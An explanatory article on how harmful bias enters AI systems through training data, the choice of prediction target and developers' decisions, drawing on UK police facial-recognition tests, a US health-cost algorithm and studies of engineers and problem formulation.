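# Managing harmful bias in AI systems: how it enters through data, model selection and developers' decisions

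## What harmful bias is and what it means to manage it

An AI system has harmful bias when it systematically treats some people or groups differently in a way that does them unjustified harm, whether or not anyone intended it. AI systems help organizations decide who gets a bank loan, a school place or a rented home, and some of these systems serve certain groups worse than others. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists "fair with harmful bias managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for handling AI risks.

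UK police, for example, use face-matching software to identify people in CCTV or phone footage. They run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests that the government commissioned. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory's full report on the tests, shows that at one setting the software found the right person in 99% of searches for people whose photograph was in the database. When the laboratory searched for people who were not in the database, so that any match was wrong, the software still returned a match in 0.04% of searches for White faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 5.5% for Black faces. For Black women the figure was 9.9%. A false match harms someone in the database, usually of the same group as the person in the footage, by making them look like a possible suspect.

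### How a model reaches a decision

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable values, often millions of them. To train one, developers collect past examples with known answers, such as old loan applications and records of who repaid. They call the quantity they want to predict, here repayment, the target. Training software runs each example through the function, compares the result with the known answer and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this until the average error over all the examples has nearly stopped falling. The fitted values determine how the model judges applicants, and nobody writes that rule down, which is one reason developers can build an unfair rule without noticing.

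The trained model takes facts about a new person and returns a number called the score. A lender's score might be the estimated chance of repayment, while in a face search the score measures how alike two photographs are. Someone then has to choose a threshold, and the system counts any score above it as a yes. The laboratory ran the police software at five thresholds. In the table, "right match" covers searches for people who were in the database, and "false match" covers searches for people who were not.

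| Threshold | Right match, all | False match, all | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 lets the software find most of the people it had missed, but nearly all the new false matches come from searches for Asian and Black faces. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but the software finds the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian faces, 91.3% for White faces and 86.9% for Black faces. This gap harms the investigation more than it harms any innocent person, so the two gaps are not equally bad. The figures are rough, since the laboratory photographed 401 volunteers,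 111 of them Black, and the 5.5% has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference from White faces.

People choose the threshold, and they can change it. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias. The model stayed the same, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the next month they got the order reversed.

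### What people mean by "bias"

In statistics, bias is error that consistently goes in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, while one whose readings scatter evenly around the right weight is only imprecise, because its errors average out. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction between systematic and random error in their NIST report, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, and add that the statistical sense of bias is too narrow to cover the risks. It doesn't take groups or harm into account, so a model that underestimates everybody's income by 5% is statistically biased even though it may treat nobody unfairly.

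US courts recognize two main forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favorably than others in a similar position because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer marks women down for being women. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group that shares such a trait. For example, an employer who rejects everyone living more than ten miles away may cause a disparate impact if the rule shuts out most Black applicants in the employer's city. Because disparate impact concerns the result of a decision rather than the reason for it, an employer can cause it without meaning to. Schwartz and colleagues point out that courts have no uniform way to measure either form. Judges often ask whether a gap between groups is larger than chance would produce, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether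 a plaintiff must also show that the gap is large enough to matter in practice.

As Ferrara (2026) explains in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, deleting the protected trait from the data does not rule out disparate treatment, because other recorded facts carry the same information. A postcode, for example, can reveal ethnicity well enough for a model to use it as a proxy. Equal results across groups do not rule it out either. A model can favor a group on one feature and penalize it on another, so that the effects cancel in the totals while individual members still face different rules from everyone else. Ferrara therefore asks that a model's workings not depend on group membership even indirectly, which goes further than the legal definition of disparate treatment.

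Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, one person is enough for a claim. The usual complaint is "screen out," which means that a person does badly on an assessment because of a disability and loses the job opportunity as a result. Even if disabled and non-disabled applicants pass an assessment at identical rates, the employer may still have screened out a blind applicant whose screen reader could not open the test. The Act can also require the employer to change the procedure for that applicant, and comparing group averages will not reveal that need.

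Psychologists use "bias" to mean a slant in human judgment. People rely on mental shortcuts, such as leaning on the first number they hear (anchoring) or noticing mainly what supports a view they already hold (confirmation bias). These shortcuts are often useful but mostly unconscious, and Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of them does not bring them under control. This is a problem for any organization whose main safeguard is having a person check the output.

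### How an accurate system can be unfair

A model's overall accuracy is an average, so it can hide a much higher error rate for a minority. If a model errs on 3% of the people in a majority that makes up 90% of the population, and on 15% of everyone else, its overall error rate is 4.2%. The developers can truthfully advertise that it is right almost 96% of the time, even though its error rate is five times higher for the minority than for the majority. Training alone does little to prevent this, because it reduces the average error and the minority contributes few of the examples.

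Accuracy can also be misleading when the records are the product of unfair treatment. Ferrara gives the example of a credit model trained on data that reflect redlining, the past practice among US lenders of refusing loans in Black neighborhoods. Such a model can maximize the lender's overall profit while still refusing minority applicants who would have repaid.

Fairness also depends on whom the system is used to search for. The National Physical Laboratory calculated which groups would appear as wrong top matches, at a threshold of 0.70, if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as the people they arrest. White men were about 69% of those arrested and 29% of the wrong top matches, while Asian men were about 7% of those arrested and 27% of the wrong matches. Black women made up 9% of the wrong matches, far above their 1% of arrests, and their share rose to 37% when the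 laboratory assumed equal numbers of searches for each group. The laboratory concluded that the make-up of the searches can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does.

*South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a Guardian story, reports that 24% of the people South Wales officers chose to scan with a phone-based face search in 2025 came from ethnic minorities, who make up about 7% of the area's population. A gap like this does not prove unfairness. Ethnic minorities account for 11% of arrests in the area, so their share of scans is about twice their share of arrests, compared with more than three times their share of the population. But arrests also depend on where officers look, so the arrest figures may themselves be skewed. Even if tests showed that the software was equally accurate on every face, they would not explain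 the disparity, because officers decide whom to scan.

NIST does not offer a single standard of fairness. It says that fairness involves both equality, roughly giving everyone the same treatment, and equity, roughly allowing for unequal starting points, and that perceptions of fairness vary between cultures and between uses of a system. The National Physical Laboratory needed a standard it could apply, so it called a system equitable if its performance did not vary between groups, if any variation was not statistically significant, or if the variation was inconsequential for the people concerned. The second condition is generous. At a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 0.6% for Black faces and zero for White ones, a difference too small for a test of this size to confirm, though a larger test might have confirmed it. A fraction of a percent is not obviously trivial across 25,000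 searches a month.

### Where bias comes from

NIST sorts the sources of AI bias into three categories, and none of them requires prejudice on anybody's part.

Systemic bias comes from how institutions work and from their history. It arises when ordinary rules and practices favor some groups over others, even if most people involved are only following the rules. If a city's train stations have no elevators, wheelchair users will barely appear in its travel records, so a model that plans services from those records will predict little demand from them.

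Statistical and computational bias comes from the data and the methods of calculation, typically because the examples do not represent the people the system will be used on. If a developer trains a model on a dataset with few members of some ethnic group, for example, the model may perform worse for that group. Cleaning the data badly or using too simple a formula for a complicated matter can have a similar effect.

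Human bias comes from the judgment of the people who build, buy and use the system. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a face match was only a lead that needed further checks. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's reporting.

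Most technical work on AI bias addresses the statistical category, through more representative datasets and fairer algorithms. Schwartz and colleagues call that work vital but argue that it misses much of the problem. Some bias enters before there is any data, when a few people decide what the problem is and whether AI should help solve it. More enters when users interpret the output, often in ways the developers did not expect. Measurement can also add to the problem, because turning a human situation into numbers removes the context needed to see who is harmed, and the numbers then look more objective than they are. A NIST drawing shows AI bias as an iceberg, with technical bias above the waterline and human and systemic bias below it.

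The drawing is not a measurement. Schwartz and colleagues based their report on a literature review, a workshop and public comments, and they do not estimate how much each source of bias contributes. The police case does support their main point, however. The Home Office responded to the laboratory's findings partly by stressing that a trained operator and an investigating officer review every match. The laboratory had not tested human review, so its figures could neither confirm nor refute that assurance. Finding the weak spots required an inspection of how officers worked.

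### Why the bias is "managed"

NIST has not always spoken of "managing" harmful bias. A 2021 NIST draft used "mitigation", and the announcement of the 2022 report still described the goal as AI that is "free from bias". The 2023 framework used "managed", but NIST's current web page, *Trustworthy and responsible SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the US administration's term for AI), uses "mitigation" again. The choice of word probably matters less than the reasons for not promising to remove bias altogether.

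The term "harmful bias" includes the adjective because not all bias is harmful. A shopping site that has learned a customer likes detective novels is biased toward those books, and the customer may be glad of it. As Schwartz and colleagues say bluntly, no one can reduce the risk of harmful bias to zero. It has too many sources, and some of them are in society at large, beyond any developer's reach.

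A system can remain unfair after its developers have reduced its biases. NIST gives the example of a system whose predictions are fairly well balanced between demographic groups but which people with disabilities, or people without good internet access, cannot use. Such a system may also widen existing inequalities. A benefits office could even out its model's error rates across ethnic groups and still take applications only through a website that many eligible people cannot use.

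Managing harmful bias therefore means finding where it may enter, measuring it, reducing it, deciding whether what remains is acceptable, and monitoring the system in use. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* calls what remains "residual risk" and advises providers to document it so that users know what they are taking on. If severe harm is already occurring, development and use should stop until the organization can control the risk. Short of that, deciding what is acceptable is the hardest step to reduce to a formula, because analysis can show how much of one good thing an organization must give up to get another, but not whether the exchange is worth making. NIST advises organizations to make that choice openly and to be able to justify it.

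By this standard, the police only partly managed the bias. They had it measured and found a setting that reduced it, but judged that the lost leads mattered more. That judgment might be defensible. The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many of the lost matches were correct, and forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although the number of people questioned by mistake is unknown. But the police did not make the choice openly. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data in the UK, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and asked for the inspection. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was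 still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Earlier that month, the government had promised an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

### The life cycle of an AI system

Schwartz and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into four stages: pre-design, design and development, deployment, and test and evaluation. In pre-design, an organization frames the problem, decides whether it needs AI, settles what the model should predict and identifies the data. These choices tend to reflect the outlook of whoever has the power to make them, and they constrain everything that follows. In design and development, the team prepares the data, chooses a model and trains it.

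Testing belongs at every stage, but much of it happens after the model is trained. The team chooses a measure of fairness, looks for disparities under realistic conditions of use, and tries to reduce the ones it finds. Monitoring begins when the system is deployed.

Responsibility often passes from the provider, which builds or sells the system, to the deployer, which uses it. NIST notes that developers often do not know how others will use what they build. For example, a provider can test a hiring model carefully on one country's applicants and then sell it to a deployer in another. If a disparity shows up in use, the team may return to earlier stages to re-examine the data or reconsider whether to use AI for the task at all.

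## Developers' first decisions: what to predict, for whom, and who decides

Most AI projects start from an aim that software cannot act on directly, such as "find good employees" or "find patients who need help." A model can learn to predict only what somebody has recorded, so developers have to replace the aim with a quantity that appears in past data. Data scientists call this step problem formulation. The quantity developers choose does much to determine who gains and who loses, and they often choose it before anyone on the team has thought about fairness.

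Suppose an employer wants personable people for its sales team. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that "personable" is hard to define and harder to measure. The employer already has sales figures, so it may decide that a good employee is one who sells a lot and have the model predict sales. People will still describe the project as a search for good employees, although the model ranks applicants by predicted sales, a narrower measure.

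### How a target can disadvantage a group

Some targets vary between groups for reasons that have little to do with the work. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that counts people as good employees if they are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from the office, they score lower on this target even when they outperform their colleagues in every other respect. This gap is not automatically illegal, because the employer may have a defensible reason to care about punctuality. But Passi and Barocas note that another target might serve the business at least as well and exclude fewer people, in which case the harm was avoidable. An employer could also deliberately choose a neutral-looking target as a proxy for race or sex, which would be disparate treatment but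 difficult to prove.

Other targets are fair in principle, but the records of them are less accurate for some groups. For instance, developers of policing software often use arrests to represent crime, although police arrest some groups more often than others for the same behavior. A model trained on arrests reproduces this skew, and ordinary testing does not reveal it because the test data are skewed in the same way. The model could predict arrests perfectly and still be wrong about crime. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), mislabeling members of a disadvantaged group hurt fairness considerably more than leaving them out of the data did.

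Even with accurate records, a target may be harder to predict for one group than for another. A lender that predicts next year's income will probably predict more accurately for salaried staff than for seasonal workers, whose past pay is less useful for predicting their future pay. If seasonal workers mostly come from one ethnic group, that group bears more of the errors.

Sometimes the aim is the problem, and changing what the model predicts won't fix it. Passi and Barocas describe how some US colleges use predictions to get the most revenue from their financial aid. A college can take a $20,000 scholarship that would have covered one poor student's tuition and split it into four $5,000 discounts for wealthier students who might otherwise go elsewhere. Those four students each pay the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. The more accurately a model predicts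 who will respond to a discount, the more aid moves from poor students to wealthier ones.

### How one company chose its target

Little research existed on how companies make these choices, so one of the two researchers spent six months of 2017 working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce company. Their main case is a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan and sells those details to dealers as sales leads. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the "quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

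Staff disagreed about what quality meant until they defined a good lead as a person whom the dealer would be willing to finance. Dealers have different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to lend. Then the data scientists found that few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, since they had little to gain by it. The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp had rough score ranges for about 10% of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. Market research and word of mouth suggested that people with scores above 500 usually got financing, so the team narrowed the task further, to predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

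By then the team was relying on a chain of proxies. The credit score stood in for the dealer's decision, which stood in for whether the person could get financing, which stood in for the quality of the lead. Each substitution was reasonable, but the substitutions changed who was at risk. Matching would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have repeated any prejudices the dealers had shown in the past. The 500 rule would have excluded everyone with a score below 500, including people whom some dealers would have financed, though it might also have led dealers to consider customers they used to ignore. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is plainly fairer, but they object that nobody at CarCorp openly discussed the question.

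The choice depended on the data the team already had, the price of getting more, and the need to keep the dealers happy. Business staff decided what quality meant, but the data scientists could rule out a definition by saying that the data would not support it. The team decided against buying extra data from the credit bureau Experian because the data scientist could not tell whether it would help without paying for it first. None of the people in these discussions was a borrower. Passi and Barocas also cite an earlier observation that teams make many such decisions quickly, before they know whether the project will work, and rarely revisit them. These findings come from one company, though the researchers saw much the same in its other projects.

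### Deciding not to build

Many of CarCorp's leads had scores recorded only as "476 to 525," a range that straddles the cutoff, and the models did barely better than chance at predicting which side a person was on. Adding free tax data by zip code did not help. About two months later, the company halted the project without finishing its model.

That was probably the right outcome, since errors near the line would have denied people loans they could have had. But the company stopped because it could not get the model to work, and it might well have gone ahead with a slightly more accurate one without anyone asking whom the errors would hurt. Afterwards, a business analyst at CarCorp made an argument that the team could have raised in the first week: people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, such as a divorce or a gambling problem, and the records do not capture those reasons.

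An organization has good reason not to build a predictive system if the aim is harmful, as it arguably is with the scholarship discounts, or if no existing data tracks the aim about equally well for every group and nobody will pay to collect better data. It should also hesitate when the decision depends on something other than a forecast, such as the effect of a program. For example, a hospital with limited places in a support program wants to know who would benefit most from one. Hospitals usually assume that the sickest patients would, so they predict sickness instead. If that assumption is wrong, the hospital will give places to the wrong patients even if its predictions are perfect.

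### The algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from US health programs that offer patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and primary care appointments. This help is expensive, so health systems use software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Outsiders rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had its inputs, scores and target, as well as the patients' health records.

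The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of risk automatically qualified for the program. For those above the 55th, the system prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of the software's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients whom the software rated as equally needy. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

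The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a Black patient had to be sicker to reach the same score. All the patients had insurance, but poorer people still find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to Black patients' lower trust in the health system and to doctors perceiving Black and White patients differently. Black patients' costs also included less for surgery and specialists and more for emergency visits and dialysis. Even a developer who had checked the accuracy of the cost predictions by race would have found almost nothing wrong.

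To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation probably overstates the change because it never brings in a sick White patient from below the line, yet people often quote 46.5% as what a fair algorithm would achieve. Three new models that the researchers trained in the same way on different targets are a better guide. The researchers tested each model on patients it had not seen and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

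| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The last three columns give the top group's share of all the costs or illness among the patients tested. Avoidable costs come from emergency visits and hospital stays. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group and captured more of the illness, while the share of avoidable costs barely changed. Even for saving money, avoidable cost was a better target than total cost, because care programs save mainly by preventing emergencies and the model trained on avoidable costs was better at finding the patients who would have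 them.

Doctors made the final decision on most enrollments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

The researchers then took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Together they tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The case became influential in large part because the change involved no special fairness technique.

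### What has happened since

Within days, New York regulators told the manufacturer, Optum, to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth, defended the product. The 84% reduction came from a trial on the manufacturer's data, and Obermeyer and colleagues described adding the improvements to the product as a goal for a future version. In 2020, Congress asked a federal health agency to review algorithms that are based on race or ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. Optum's algorithm had not used race, so a review limited to algorithms that do would miss similar ones.

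Counting diagnoses is better than counting dollars, but a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, a later paper, warns that where minority patients are underdiagnosed, measures that rely on diagnoses also understate their needs. The new target may therefore have kept some of the old bias, and the 84% figure does not account for undiagnosed illness.

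Developers who must use a poor target can limit the damage by giving the model less information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data. One model used all 150 available facts about each patient, while the other used 128 facts about current health and excluded past costs and demographics. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

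This goes against the usual advice to give a model everything available. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offenses to build up the same record where there are more police. A model given the neighborhood will nevertheless rate that person as the higher risk, because it correctly predicts more arrests there.

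Zanger-Tishler and colleagues express this as a formula. Among people who look the same on all the other facts, let V be the variance of the predictions (how much they vary) once the model also has the extra fact. Let C be the covariance of those predictions with the true outcome, which is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together. Adding the fact changes the model's average squared error about the true outcome by V − 2C, so the fact helps only if C is more than half of V. In the neighborhood example C is negative, and because V can't be negative, the extra fact makes the model worse at predicting crime even as it gets better at predicting arrests. Developers can't calculate C without data on the true outcome, so when they have none, they have to rely on what they know about how the records came about.

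### An experiment on the engineers

Public debate offers two competing explanations for biased software, prejudiced programmers and skewed data. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) compared them in *Biased Programmers?* by asking about 400 machine learning engineers to each write an algorithm that predicts people's math scores from the sort of biographical facts found on a job application. About 80% were students doing the task as graded homework for a university training course, and the rest were experienced freelancers. The researchers then used each algorithm to predict the scores of 20,000 new people whose real scores they had. They also tested the algorithms on pairs of applicants who were identical except for sex, to see whether the prediction changed.

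The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received a skewed sample, which the conference abstract of *Biased Programmers?* (2020) describes as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at math. Of these three, one got nothing more, another got a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the last got the reminder plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. Within every group, they also varied the rewards for good performance.

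Better data reduced bias the most. About a third of the benefit arose because engineers with good data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to rewards. Rewards and good data seem to work best together, and a bonus for fairness may achieve little if engineers can see that their data are hopeless. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mostly by reducing their scatter, so the systematic error largely remained. The technical paper helped engineers who understood and applied it. Most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and they produced worse algorithms than engineers who received only the reminder.

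Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were women, members of minorities or low scorers on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased code. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference for those groups. VentureBeat nevertheless covered the study under the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, which the findings on individual engineers don't support.

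Background did affect which mistakes engineers made. Engineers of the same sex tended to make the same mistakes, and two men's errors were especially likely to match. The more similar the errors, the less a team gains by averaging its members' predictions. If two algorithms are equally good and their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the averaged error is (1 + r)/2 times that of a single algorithm. Averaging removes only 10% of the variance when the correlation is 0.8, but 40% when it is 0.2. (These correlations are illustrative and not from the study.) In the study, averaging a man's algorithm with a woman's added equally useful but less similar information, which improved the predictions.

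### Whether diverse teams and consultation reduce bias

The experiment gives limited support to the claim that diverse teams build fairer systems. A mixed team can do better than its members would alone, but only if the project combines their separate work. On this evidence, hiring a woman instead of a man to write the algorithm would not make it less biased. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares, such as one from a skewed dataset they all used.

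A larger gap in the evidence is that the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues could not test whether diversity affects the choice of what to predict. They told every engineer to predict a standardized test score, which they could measure well. Diversity might matter most at that earlier stage, when somebody needs to notice that spending on health care is a poor guide to sickness.

The case for consulting the people affected is similar. *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health* calls knowledge of community engagement crucial for avoiding bias and cites the health-cost algorithm as a warning. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered that algorithm's bias by comparing its scores with medical records, so the example shows the value of checking a target against data. It doesn't show whether consultation would have caught the problem, though patients could plausibly have told the developers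 that they skip appointments because they can't get time off work.

There are several ways to collect people's views before building a system. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali first list everyone with a stake in the system, including those who have no say in it, such as patients or job applicants. They then write short fictional scenes in which a particular bias affects one of these people, and ask human participants and a language model which harms could follow. The harms they ask about include lost opportunities, worse service, damaged relationships, demeaning stereotypes and wider social effects. They record the answers in a grid of stakeholders against types of bias. In trials on medical diagnosis and hiring, the harms participants expected from a given bias depended on the setting and on which stakeholder they were considering.

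A grid like this can help a team find harms it would not have thought of, and Tantalaki and colleagues argue that experts working alone may draw up too narrow a list. But the answers are opinions about imaginary cases, so they do not establish that the harms would occur or that consulting people leads a team to build a fairer system. Consultation also achieves nothing unless someone with the authority to change the target acts on it. At CarCorp, that person would have had to weigh a borrower's objection against the dealers' business and the price of new data.

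Diverse teams and consultation therefore help developers find problems, but they are poor evidence that a system has none. An organization that cites either as proof of fairness should still have to show how its prediction target performs for each group.

### A procedure for choosing the target

The steps below take a small team a few days if the data already exist, and much longer if it has to collect them.

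1. Write down the aim in ordinary words, and whose aim it is. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advises doing this before touching the data, by describing what an ideal algorithm would tell the person making the decision. If there are two aims, write down both. *Introducing the Team Card* reads the health-cost case as an unresolved choice between cutting costs and widening access to care.

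2. List several candidate targets, along with the option of building nothing. For each one, spell out every substitution between the aim and the recorded number, as in CarCorp's chain from quality to credit score.

3. For each candidate, write down who would bear each kind of error and how badly it would hurt them. A patient whom the software wrongly passes over loses care, while one whom it wrongly selects takes up a nurse's time. People outside the team can help most at this step.

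4. Find a measure of the aim that comes from a different source than the target, and compare the two by group. Take people with about the same value of the target, or the same score from a quick trial model, and see whether one group does better or worse on the independent measure. If Black patients with equal predicted costs have worse blood tests, cost understates their need.

5. Decide who has the authority to choose, and have them record their reasons and a date for looking at the choice again. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* would have the developer and the deployer check the target together before the system goes into use, under an independent auditor.

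For the sales job at the start of this section, the notes from the middle steps might look like this.

| Candidate target | Who could lose out | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | Staff whom managers gave poorer territories | Sales compared with others in the same territory |
| Supervisor's rating | Groups whom supervisors underrate | Customer retention, by group |
| Rarely late | People who live far from the office | Sales and retention among staff who are often late |

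Teams are most likely to skip the comparison by group in step 4. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* rightly asks whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs, but the developers of the health-cost algorithm could have answered yes in good faith, because sicker people do cost more on average. Only the comparison by race showed the problem. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests testing several possible prediction tasks for bias before choosing one. The sample does not always have to be large. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets using 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that this was enough to identify the least biased target.

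The independent measure must not share the target's flaw. Convictions are a poor check on arrests, because a conviction normally follows an arrest. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues mention a better check, in which researchers used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people really speed and found that police still ticketed some neighborhoods more than others. If a good measure is too expensive to collect for everyone, they recommend collecting it for a smaller group. The smaller dataset may not be enough to train a model, but it can show which facts to leave out. If no such measure is possible, the team can simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions and check whether its choice remains sound. If the answer depends on assumptions that nobody can check, the team has a strong reason to reconsider building the system.

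## Collecting, labeling and checking the data

Different flaws in the examples a model learns from can produce the same test result but need different fixes. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, so she collects more pictures of women and the gap shrinks. The other has a model that seldom rates women as suitable for a job. He also collects more records of women, but nothing changes because his labels are ratings that people gave to past candidates, and the new ratings have the same slant as the old ones.

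Suresh and Guttag list six sources of harm. Historical, representation and measurement bias arise in the data, aggregation bias in the model, evaluation bias in testing, and deployment bias in use. A later version of the list adds learning bias, in which modeling choices widen gaps in performance. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) applies this version to voice identification. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also includes the failure to record important variables as a source of bias. The categories overlap, and one dataset can have several of these flaws.

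### Past discrimination, accurately recorded

A model trained on accurate data can still learn something its builders do not want. In 2018, women ran 5% of the 500 largest US companies. An image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate but reinforced a stereotype, and Google changed its results to show more women. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, classify Amazon's abandoned hiring tool as the same kind of problem. Amazon had trained it on ten years of résumés, mostly from men, and it learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's."

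Comparing the records with reality will not reveal this flaw, because the records are accurate. A team can instead count how often each group has the favorable outcome and then investigate how any gap arose. Schwartz and colleagues recommend simple counts like these, along with a check for Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the totals disappears or reverses inside subgroups. Suppose one department hires half its applicants and another hires a tenth, each at the same rate for men and women. If 80 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, the company hires 42 men and 18 women. The team should look at who applies where, and why, before blaming the hiring managers.

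The counts alone cannot show whether the gap is unfair, because the table would look the same whether women preferred the second department or recruiters steered them toward it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, make the general point that opposing accounts of how a dataset came about can fit it equally well. Every method of measuring or removing bias therefore rests on assumptions from outside the data, some of them ethical.

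### Groups that are missing or scarce

A model's predictions are less certain for kinds of people who rarely appear in its training data. ImageNet is a widely used collection of 1.2 million labeled pictures. About 45% of them came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Suresh and Guttag cite research showing that a classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognizing things such as a bridegroom in pictures from India or Pakistan than in pictures from North America and Western Europe.

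Such gaps often arise because developers use the data that is easiest to get. Data from a smartphone app, for example, will underrepresent older and poorer people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. Even a random sample can include too few members of a small group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 2,000 people will contain about 100 of its members, and only a handful in each subgroup once the team divides them by sex and age.

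If the test data also has too few people from a group, the overall score can hide the system's errors on that group. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the pictures in two collections that developers used to compare face-analysis systems. A system that misclassified every one of those women could still have scored above 92% on either collection. Developers can check for this problem by comparing each group's share of the training and test data with its share of the people the system will be used on, including combinations such as older women from one ethnic group.

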